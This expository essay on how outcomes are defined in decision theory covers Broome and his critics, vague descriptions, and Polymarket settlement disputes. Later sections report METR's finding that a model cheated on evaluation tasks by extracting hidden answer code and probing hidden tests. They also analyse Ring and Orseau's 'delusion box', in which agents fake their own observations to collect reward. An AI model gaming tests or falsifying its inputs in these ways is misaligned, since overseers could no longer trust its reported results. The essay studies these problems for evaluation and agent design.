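Broome answered by counting two outcomes as separate exactly when some difference between them could rationally support a preference for one over the other. He called such a difference a *justifier*. He also offered a version that lets people draw distinctions as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Either version would stop Herb from using his split, as long as the name of the rejected company isn't a justifier.

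In Broome's theory, a justifier has to make an outcome better or worse. If staying at home to avoid the mountains really is cowardly, as Maurice believes, then it is worse than staying at home to avoid Rome, and he may treat the two as different.

Filipović changes the story slightly to show how hard this rule is to apply. In the new version, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one, so he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His feeling makes the outcome worse if it is a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home, but the rule was supposed to determine whether it is.

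If feeling silly counts as a difference between outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't, because both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. Broome would then need a list of rationally allowed feelings. If feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that requires him to ignore something he cares about. Philosophers disagree even about the original example. Mamou applies Broome's principle to Maurice and concludes that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, while Filipović concludes that they are different if Maurice is right about cowardice.

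The philosopher James Dreier tried to separate Maurice from less reasonable people without judging their reasons. In his test, Maurice compares mountaineering with "home when the alternative is Rome". He could never face that choice in practice, because the alternative to home would be mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without any question of cowardice, and ask himself whether he would like that more than mountaineering. His new ranking implies that he should. If he agrees, his preferences are transitive. If he doesn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care which alternative he is turning down, his preferences are irrational.

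Preferences that nobody can act on have a similar precedent in Savage's own theory, which includes acts that lead to the same outcome in every state of the world, though people can rarely choose one. But an onlooker can't use Dreier's test. If the courier robot's log recorded that it chose neighbours over doorsteps, doorsteps over lockers and lockers over neighbours, the engineer couldn't tell from the log how the robot would rank "neighbour when the alternative is a doorstep" against a locker.

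Mamou doubts that the test identifies the right people even when they answer it honestly. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves cities. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, yet she fails the test he passes because she has no reason to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains.

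Another character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she does prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Italy. She passes the test, but her feelings about Rome explain her cycle, and the test was about home. Dreier could reply that Mauricette and Alanis should split Rome instead, and that the test should then use the comparisons created by that split. Mamou answers that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational, and would still need some way to know which outcomes to split.

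Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier, because Herb may well have all the imaginary preferences that his new ranking needs. He thinks Fiat is a good investment when the alternative is Renault, so he plausibly prefers that outcome to Volkswagen, and he prefers it to Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. Filipović concludes that Dreier must accept Herb as rational. The test still rules out people whose imaginary preferences don't fit their choices, but it can't rule out a cycle that someone stands by consistently.

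Mamou's own solution is to deny that choosing a description is part of decision theory. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball from an urn, the bettor is assumed to care only about the money. If the bettor liked looking at red balls, the outcomes would have to include the colour. He argues that every decision problem comes with the same assumption, that its description already contains everything relevant to the agent. Extra details, such as a room temperature that is the same whatever the agent does, make no difference to the choice.

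On this view, Maurice can't use both the list of three outcomes and the list of four, because they disagree about whether cowardice matters to him and only one can be right. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, but fine if it left something out, in which case decision theorists should assess the list of four. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to determine which list is right. He thinks combining it with decision theory would make mistakes hard to trace, since anyone accused of a bad decision could blame the description instead.

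This separation moves the problem to a theory that nobody has written yet, though it is tidy and probably matches what many decision theorists already assume. Herb cares whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen, so a complete description of what matters to him has to include that alternative. Filipović argues that this will happen in nearly every case. If the agent's interests determine both the list of outcomes and their ranking, then an agent who ranks an outcome in two places has some reason for doing so, and that reason justifies splitting it into two outcomes.

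A ban on descriptions that only name the alternative wouldn't solve this. Filipović imagines that Herb thinks Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, but considers this only when he compares the two. The ban would allow this reason because it cites a fact about Fiat's country, but it is still a terrible reason to split the outcome. To exclude it, someone has to judge that it is a bad reason, which Broome's critics hoped to avoid.

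### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović proposes to stop splitting outcomes according to what the agent turned down. An outcome would be something a person can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives were. Staying at home would be a single outcome, and Maurice's feelings about cowardice would be among his reasons for ranking it. His preferences would then be intransitive, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational. The axioms would hold only in some domains of choice.

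Filipović thinks any outside limit on splitting outcomes would make rationality depend on context anyway. Whether it is cowardly to avoid a mountain, and whether cowardice is bad, depends partly on where Maurice lives and what people there admire. One person could then be rational and another irrational, with the same preferences and reasoning, because they live in different places. If context has to enter somewhere, Filipović would rather use it to decide where an axiom applies than to decide what counts as an outcome.

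Coarse outcomes also fit the usual defence of transitivity, the money pump. A money pump works by trading things, and a trader can sell Maurice a trip to Rome but can't sell him "home, not a coward". Splitting home into two outcomes makes Maurice's preferences transitive, but he can still be money-pumped. Suppose he has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, then a little more to stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountaineering trip again. Refusing would make him a coward, so he pays a third time and is back where he started.

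Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice. The new offer turns "home, not a coward" into "home, a coward" without his agreement, and Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replied that the trader has no secret knowledge and is only making offers that Maurice is free to refuse. Broome seems right that Maurice loses something when the offer arrives. But that makes the money pump a poor argument for transitivity among finely described outcomes, since it can exploit a person whose preferences over them are transitive.

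Money pumps may not be a serious threat in practice. Filipović cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms. The review found no evidence that anyone had exploited these people with a money pump. He also points out that a money pump depends on the victim always trading up to a preferred option. Someone who takes the first acceptable offer and then stops looking will never complete the cycle of trades.

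The drawback of this last suggestion is that if all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he will take whichever he hears about first, regardless of his preferences between them. Filipović presents his proposal as a brief draft and leaves open which rule a person should use in which situation. Somebody would have to work that out before an engineer could apply the proposal. The engineer would also need to decide what counts as the same thing to own or exchange, which isn't always obvious. Filipović agrees with Dreier that $100 from a thief differs from $100 as a gift, because a person could end up with either one, regardless of what the alternatives were.

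### Outcomes that include the choice

Under Filipović's rule, an outcome's description can include how a person got something, but not what they turned down to get it. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example involving good manners in which the rejected option matters a great deal.

In Mamou's version of the example, a friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one is left. If the choice is between an orange and a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Between an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. But between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one:

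big apple > orange > small apple > big apple

Few people would see anything wrong with these choices. The guest likes big apples best but doesn't want to be greedy, and taking the big apple is greedy only when it leaves the friend with a smaller one. The guest's choice depends on the menu, meaning the whole set of options, and not just on what each fruit is like.

Sen later distinguished two ways of describing the result. A *culmination outcome* includes only what the person ends up with, such as a big apple. A *comprehensive outcome* also covers the process that led to it, including the act of choosing. If the friend hands over the big apple, the guest can enjoy it with a clear conscience. If the guest grabs it from a plate that also holds a small apple, the culmination outcome is the same but the comprehensive outcome is worse.

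Comprehensive outcomes explain the guest's behaviour better than a list of fruit does, but they don't solve Herb's case, because "buying Fiat after turning down Volkswagen" is also a comprehensive outcome. Most people accept the guest's distinction and reject Herb's because they recognise greed as a reason but can't make sense of Herb's feelings about Fiat.

Comprehensive outcomes also include part of the past. To know whether the guest was greedy, someone has to know what was on the plate and who picked up the apple, and both may be unclear once the fruit is gone. A comprehensive outcome is a short sequence of events, although it usually leaves out most of what happened.

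### Does anyone return to the same state?

All these examples assume that the same option can be offered more than once. Maurice's cycle would disappear, without any appeal to cowardice, if the option of staying home that he was offered on Monday were a different outcome from the one he was offered on Tuesday. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo argues that outcomes normally differ in this way for an agent that ranks states of the world.

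His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The trip looks like a money pump because the traveller is back in the same place and $150 poorer, but the traveller is also slightly older, may be sunburned, and remembers the journey, and the sun has moved. If a state is a complete description of the world at one moment, the traveller ends in a different state from the starting one, so the three payments don't form a cycle.

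The same applies to every other series of choices. The states on offer differ each time, if only because the agent remembers what it did before. No observed behaviour can therefore count as incoherent under Ngo's first definition of coherence, which ranks states. The outcomes are already distinct when described completely, so nobody has to split them deliberately, as Herb did.

People don't normally apply such a strict standard. Suppose someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later. Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences. Strictly, the two offers lead to different outcomes, because someone who accepts the second also remembers refusing the first, but hardly anyone would think this difference explained the change of mind. People also ignore the exact pattern of static on a television screen and the exact moment when a leaf rustles. No coherence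 theorem prevents an agent from caring about these things enough to reverse its preferences.

Not all memories can be ignored this way, because the traveller may have learned something useful on the trip. Whoever compares the two visits to San Francisco therefore has to decide which memories are relevant and which can be ignored, like the static.

Ngo concludes that coherence over states rules something out only if the states are first grouped by the features humans consider important. Even then, the grouping must leave out features that extend over time, such as whether someone has read a book every year. He would rather give up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which he thinks is more explicitly subjective.

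## Deciding whether an outcome has obtained

Suppose the shop and its engineer have agreed on a list of outcomes and on which differences matter. On Friday night, somebody still has to decide which outcome occurred, and this can fail in three ways. The robot may have left the parcel half under the customer's gate, where everyone can see it but nobody can agree whether it counts as delivered. It may have left the parcel on the step at 4:10, but the parcel was gone by 4:15. Or it may have handed over a soaked parcel in front of the shop's owner, so that the owner and the customer both know what happened but neither could prove it in court.

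More evidence would help with the missing parcel and the soaked one, but not with the parcel under the gate, where the difficulty is deciding what "delivered" means.

### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help people make difficult choices, use the *clarity test* to identify vague descriptions. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, writes in *Decision Analysis* that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". He imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but never exercises judgement. A description passes if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what anybody meant.

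The statement "The parcel was delivered by Friday" fails the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant knows where the parcel was at every moment of the week, but can't say whether the statement is true until someone at the shop decides what counts as "delivered by Friday".

| Question | One shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Does an empty box count? | No, the book must be inside |
| Who may take it? | Any adult who lives at the address |
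| Who lives there? | Anyone who slept there on at least 16 of the last 30 nights |
| When does the handover happen? | When that person supports the box's whole weight |
| What if they hand it straight back? | They must still be supporting it ten seconds later |
| Does a soaked book count? | Only if it is at most 5 grams heavier than when it left the shop |
| Does "by Friday" include Friday? | Yes, until midnight |
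| Midnight where? | At the customer's address |

The description now reads: "Before midnight at the end of Friday, local time at the customer's address, a person aged 18 or over who has slept there on at least 16 of the last 30 nights takes the whole weight of the box from the robot and is still supporting it ten seconds later. The box contains the book, which weighs at most 5 grams more than when it left the shop."

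That took eight decisions, and the words "from the robot" added a ninth that nobody asked for, because they exclude a parcel that the robot left with a neighbour and the neighbour carried round on Friday evening. All nine depend on what the shop wants rather than on what happened on Friday, and a pharmacy would make most of them differently.

The new description also gets some easy cases wrong. It implies that a customer who takes the parcel and puts it down on the hall table after three seconds hasn't received the book, but that a customer whose book has lost half its pages has. Anyone at the shop could have judged both cases correctly before the rewriting. Even with the new description, the clairvoyant might hesitate over a book without a cover. In practice, people stop rewriting when they judge that they are unlikely to meet a case that the description leaves open.

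### Caring about something vague for its own sake

The rewriting replaced a vague condition with a precise one. Whether the shop lost anything depends on whether it makes sense to care about the vague condition itself. On this question, Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, argues against the philosopher Andrew Bacon, who holds that it is never rational to want something vague for its own sake.

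Most philosophers think that every proposition is precise, which would leave nothing to argue about. Spencer's argument applies only if they are wrong, and he gives some reasons to think they might be. For example, somebody can know that Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and still be unsure whether he is bald, and no precise fact about his hair would remove that uncertainty.

Like Bacon, Spencer assumes that every proposition is either true or false. There is then some exact number of hairs at which Harry stops being bald, although nobody can find out what it is. On this assumption, a clairvoyant who knew every truth would know whether Harry is bald, so even the vaguest description would pass the clarity test. The test is useful only if the clairvoyant knows only the precise facts.

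Spencer holds all the precise facts fixed and asks whether it would still matter which side of the border a case falls on. He starts by supposing that painfulness comes in exact degrees and that a certain sensation's degree makes it a borderline case of pain. Someone who wants there to be no pain, purely for its own sake, will hope that this sensation isn't a pain. But its degree of painfulness is already settled, so they can only be hoping that the threshold for pain is a little higher. Spencer finds that bizarre. He thinks the same of someone who knows all the precise facts about a relationship and still hopes that it counts as a friendship.

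He doesn't call such desires irrational, since the Humean view that protected Herb would allow them too. Bacon can't easily reject them for being strange, because his theory permits wanting a glass to be at least 65.72% full for its own sake but forbids wanting it to be at least pretty full.

Moral questions seem to work differently. Spencer borrows a case from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes. Suppose he looks at his phone for 30 seconds, and this is a borderline case. Darryl could know exactly how long he looked away and exactly how negligent that was, and still worry that he had done wrong. Spencer says we would worry about Darryl if he didn't care at all whether he had mistreated his daughter.

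Consent, rights, and the comparison between a long mild pain and a short intense one also have borderline cases. If Bacon is right, rationality sometimes forbids preferring the morally better of two situations, even supposing it is better. Spencer doubts that rationality could require this.

Spencer's last example is truth. Suppose people guess the greatest number of hairs one could pluck from a man's head without making him bald, and someone guesses each possible number. Exactly one guess is right, and nobody will ever know which. He thinks it is still reasonable to want one's own guess to be right, because being right is the point of guessing.

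The argument depends on the reader's reaction to Darryl. A defender of Bacon could answer that worry is a good habit in parents, who rarely know the precise facts, and that it persists in the one case where it is no longer useful. Spencer replies that parents' worry isn't entirely due to uncertainty about how long they looked away. That seems true, but it doesn't show that the rest of the worry is rational.

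Delivery looks more like pain than like permissibility. Once the shop knows exactly where the box lay, who could reach it and how wet it was, it has little reason to care whether this counts as a delivery (unless it had promised one, since whether it kept its promise is a moral question). An engineer can therefore replace "delivered" with a precise description and lose little. But if Spencer is right, replacing "with the customer's consent" with "after the customer pressed the green button" changes the robot's purpose.

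### Facts that nobody has

A description can pass the clarity test even when nobody can tell whether the outcome has obtained. Whether an adult took the parcel at 4:12 is a clear question, but if nobody was looking, only the test's hypothetical clairvoyant could answer it. The robot's sensors may not help, since their readings can be wrong. The usual remedy is to put the evidence into the description, so that the parcel counts as delivered only if a photograph confirms it before midnight, but this makes the photograph part of the outcome.

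A June 2026 dispute on Polymarket shows how much can depend on that change. Polymarket is a website where people bet on yes-or-no questions by trading shares that pay a dollar if their answer proves right. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes how the site settles a bet. Polymarket publishes a rule for each question, defining what counts as the event and often which sources will be used to decide whether it happened. After the event or the deadline, somebody proposes an answer through a service called UMA. Anyone may dispute it within a set time, and if someone does, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote.

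Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket argued for "No" because nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline. After the dispute began, it added a note to the page that later confirmations wouldn't count. Traders complained that most of the $80 million in trading came before the note, and the question went to a vote of token holders.

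The clairvoyant would have answered "Yes", because a sale of Bitcoin is a clear event. The traders disagreed about whether they had bet on a sale or on a confirmed sale. Even researchers who study these markets find it hard to avoid the second reading. *Whether Is Not When* dates each event by the first report on the Web that satisfies the market's rule, rather than by the date the market settles, which depends on how long the disputes last. This is sensible, since anyone can look up the date of a report, but it would probably put Strategy's sale on 1 June, a day after the deadline.

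Some descriptions depend on facts that nobody could know in time. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. If "permanent" means that the peace never ends, the clairvoyant can say whether the requirement is met, but everyone else would have to wait for ever. If it means that the signatories call the peace permanent, anybody can check the text, but the bet is then about the agreement's wording.

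### Observable and verifiable

Everyone involved with the soaked parcel knows the facts. Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if both parties to the contract can see it, and *verifiable* if they could also prove it to a court or some other outsider. The state of the parcel was observable but not verifiable. A promise to refund customers for soaked parcels is therefore worth little, because if the shop denies that the parcel was wet, a judge has only the customer's word against the shop's.

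People tend to write contracts about things they can prove, such as signatures, photographs and dates on receipts. Each stands in for something the parties care about more, but either can be present without the other. For example, a signature shows only that somebody signed. If there is no good stand-in, the parties may leave the matter out of the contract and agree instead on who will decide it.

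An outsider can sometimes get the truth from the parties by asking them separately. Suppose the refund is $20, and the shop and the customer each report "wet" or "dry" in a sealed envelope. If both write "wet", the shop pays the refund. If the reports differ, there is no refund and each pays a $30 fine. A shop that expects the customer to be honest about a wet parcel does better to admit it and lose $20 than to lie and lose $30. A customer who expects the shop to be honest has no reason to lie either.

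The weakness is that dishonest reporting can also be stable. If each party expects the other to write "dry" whatever happened, each avoids the fine by writing "dry" too. The fine is for disagreeing, so matching reports are evidence of the truth only if the parties expect each other to be truthful.

UMA's votes have a similar weakness. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Mint, says that UMA financially penalises people who vote with the minority. UMA says this pushes voters towards the correct outcome, but it also gives them a reason to vote for the answer they expect the others to choose. The report also found that, over a year, at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the answer. In most disputes, the ten largest holdings accounted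 for more than half of the votes. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote.

### Zelenskyy's suit

The best-known dispute of this kind was over a bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit. In February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked him why he wasn't wearing one. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* recounts that he promised to wear a *kostyum* once the war was over. Betting on a suit therefore began as a way of betting on peace, and in April the price of "Yes" was around 6 cents. The Ukrainian word *kostyum* covers business suits, but also uniforms and other matching outfits.

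Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* gives the rule for the market that caused the trouble. The answer would be "Yes" if authentic photographs or video of Zelenskyy wearing a suit were both taken and published between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The rule named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for settling the question, but it didn't define a suit.

On 24 June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. According to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), some traders thought this was obviously a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and that the jacket and trousers didn't match. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* names the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Post* among the outlets that called it a suit. So had a Polymarket account that 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to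 War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* describes as run by the community. But on 1 July Polymarket announced that credible reporting had not reached a consensus.

Token holders voted three times, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results as shares of the tokens committed to each vote. The answer that he had not worn a suit yet received 92.74% in the dispute of 25 June and 93.76% in the dispute of 30 June. In the last dispute, on 4 July, "no suit" received 93.25% and "yes" received 5.44%. The market settled as "No" on 8 July.

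By then the trading volume had reached $242 million. Volume counts the same share again every time somebody sells it, so this isn't the amount people stood to win or lose. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57% of the volume, or about $138 million, came in the last six days. What Zelenskyy had worn during the period was already on record by that point, so those traders were betting on the ruling.

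Everyone had seen the same photographs, so no evidence was missing. The clairvoyant could have described every seam of the jacket and would still have had to ask what a suit is. Polymarket's rule left that question to the press, but somebody then had to decide which outlets were credible, how many of them made a consensus, and whether a headline about a president "in a suit" was a judgement about the clothes or just a quick description of a photograph. A smaller market in March 2025, whose rule appears in Struct's *Zelenskyy puts on a suit*, relied on the images instead. The same approach wouldn't have helped in June, because nobody disputed the images.

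A definition of "suit" might have helped, such as "a jacket with lapels and trousers made from the same cloth". The voters instead had a precedent, because Zelenskyy had worn the same outfit in Berlin on 28 May, and The Defiant reports that UMA ruled then that it wasn't a suit. Polymarket Guide suggests that many of those who insisted on "Yes" were newcomers who didn't know how earlier disputes had gone, and notes that the price of "Yes" stayed below 20 cents in the final days.

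Following precedent is a reasonable way to apply a vague word, and courts do it routinely. But the penalty for voting with the minority would have led to much the same result whatever the voters thought of the jacket. We therefore can't infer much from the 93% majority about how many of them considered the question and decided that the jacket wasn't a suit. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected accusations that large holders had manipulated the vote.

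### Three scores for one model

A test of an AI system should be easier to settle than a bet about clothes, since its designers choose the tasks and a computer marks the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.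 METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest figure is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The top of the interval for 71 hours is about five and a half years.

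The way an evaluator treats cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the three attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first figure puts the model's horizon below that length of task, and the other two put it above. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

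A single pass mark didn't show how each task had been defined. A model that finds the answer in the source code has succeeded if the task was to satisfy the marking program, but not if it was to write the software. The final submission may look the same whether the model found the answer or wrote the software, so METR has to examine how the model produced it. Somebody also has to decide which constraints a task's designer "expected", since designers don't write all of them down. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

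Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants honest work, but it probably underestimates ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the figure. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

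Readers have to take part of this on trust. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and saw material it couldn't publish, including reports of incidents inside OpenAI, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the economists' terms, the two organisations could observe facts they couldn't verify to anyone else.

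### Tests that failed working code

METR's problem was that a model could pass without doing the work, but a model can also do the work and still fail. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the description and the existing code, writes a change, and passes if the changed code satisfies tests that it never sees. The project's own programmers wrote those tests to check their own solution.

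OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they found. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. One problem was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the tests checked what the code did.

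In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. For example, a project's programmers had fixed three faults in one mathematical function at the same time. The benchmark described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed. The other seven problems had various defects.

OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit gives no figure for the 362 problems it didn't cover. OpenAI describes all 82 in its opening summary as having tests that reject correct code, but its detailed account includes faults in the problem descriptions.

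Using the tests to mark other people's solutions required a judgement, left implicit in the tests, about which differences between two programs matter. The project's programmers never had to make this judgement, because they were checking a solution they had already written, and its function names were right by definition. OpenAI had already tried to make it in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500, but many faults remained.

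Passing the tests was also doubtful evidence. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing that problem's tests shows that the model had seen the answer, or something close to it, during training.

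OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes another audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks are impossible to solve, in some cases because the tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose. The two estimates may differ partly because a task can be broken without being impossible. Auditors also have to decide how much a description may leave a competent programmer to work out, and two careful people could decide differently.

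## What an agent can tell from its own observations

Suppose the shop's description of delivery passes the clarity test, so a clairvoyant could always say whether a delivery happened. But the courier robot receives only sensor readings, and it has to work out from them whether it has succeeded.

The engineer can assign utilities to the sensor readings or to the state of the world they represent. A *utility function over observations* is 1 whenever the robot's sensor reads "delivered". A *utility function over the modelled world* is 1 when the model the robot uses to interpret its readings indicates that the customer has the parcel.

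Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and the sensor is right 95% of the time whether or not the attempt succeeds. An honest attempt then produces the reading "delivered" with probability

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The first term covers successes that the sensor reports correctly, and the second covers failures that it reports as successes. The robot could instead stay in the shop and tape a photograph of an empty bay over the sensor. The sensor would then read "delivered" with probability 1, although the robot had made no delivery.

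| Option | Expected utility over observations | Expected utility over the modelled world |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the delivery | 0.77 | 0.8 |
| Fake the reading | 1 | 0 |

The two utility functions rank the options in opposite orders. A better sensor wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would raise the 0.77 only to 0.8. A robot that maximises utility over observations will attempt the delivery only if the engineer makes faking impossible or lowers its utility enough to remove its advantage.

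### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this temptation more generally. Its agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent with a given utility function would do if its intelligence were unlimited.

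Ring and Orseau gave such agents a *delusion box*, which stands for any means an agent has of changing its own inputs. One part of each action acts on the rest of the environment, and the other is a program for the box. Everything the environment sends back passes through that program before the agent observes it. The program changes nothing at first, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent chooses.

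A *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward for honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), because even without a box the reward can't exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.77, as it is for the courier, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 81% sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner.

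A *goal-seeking agent* receives utility once, when its observations pass a test, and each step of delay halves the amount. Suppose a real delivery takes three steps, but the box can display a completed delivery in one. The agent will then fake the delivery even if it thinks the box has just over a one-in-four chance of existing.

A *prediction-seeking agent* receives utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict.

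The *knowledge-seeking agent* is the only one that doesn't use the box consistently. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about the environment from output that it programmed itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box must be unable to generate truly random observations and the agent must be unable to predict the environment. A shop would have little use for a knowledge-seeking agent, because it would care about parcels only for what it could learn from them.

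Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because the box already guarantees it the maximum reward and the only remaining threat is a change to its program.

### Utility over a learned model

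People care about many things they can't currently observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives his dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs and not his view of them, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them less accurate.

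He proposed to build agents that work in the same way. The agent first learns a model of its environment, choosing the one that best balances simplicity against fit with its history. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the parts of the world it can't see:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and q is the model. Each z is a possible course of hidden events in the model, such as the parcel reaching the customer, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given the history.

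For the courier, u(h) is the probability that the customer has the parcel. If the robot makes an honest attempt and reads "delivered", u(h) is 0.76/0.77, or about 0.99. If it reads "not delivered", u(h) is 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17. The average over both readings is 0.8, as in the table. If the robot fakes the reading, it also sees "delivered", but u(h) is 0 because the history includes the act of covering the sensor. Hibbard's utility function depends on actions as well as observations, so it can assign different utilities to histories with the same reading. He therefore doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose results concern utility functions that use observations alone.

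In the second of Hibbard's two small examples, the environment contains a yes-or-no variable that the agent observes directly. The agent receives utility 1 each time it correctly guesses the variable's next value. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that replaces its observations with made-up ones loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

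The agent in this example has a motive to watch because its utility depends on guessing correctly. The courier robot's utility depends on where the parcel is, so accurate readings help only if the robot can act on them. Suppose a return trip reduces utility by 0.3 and has an 80% chance of delivering a parcel that the first trip didn't. Without a reading, a return trip isn't worthwhile because its expected gain is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With an accurate sensor, the robot can return only when the reading is "not delivered". This reading has a probability of 0.23, which includes a 0.19 probability that the parcel really is undelivered. Returning only in these cases therefore adds 0.19 × 0.8 − 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.08, to the robot's expected utility.

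Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will behave this way. He also noted that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment gains nothing by continuing to watch it.

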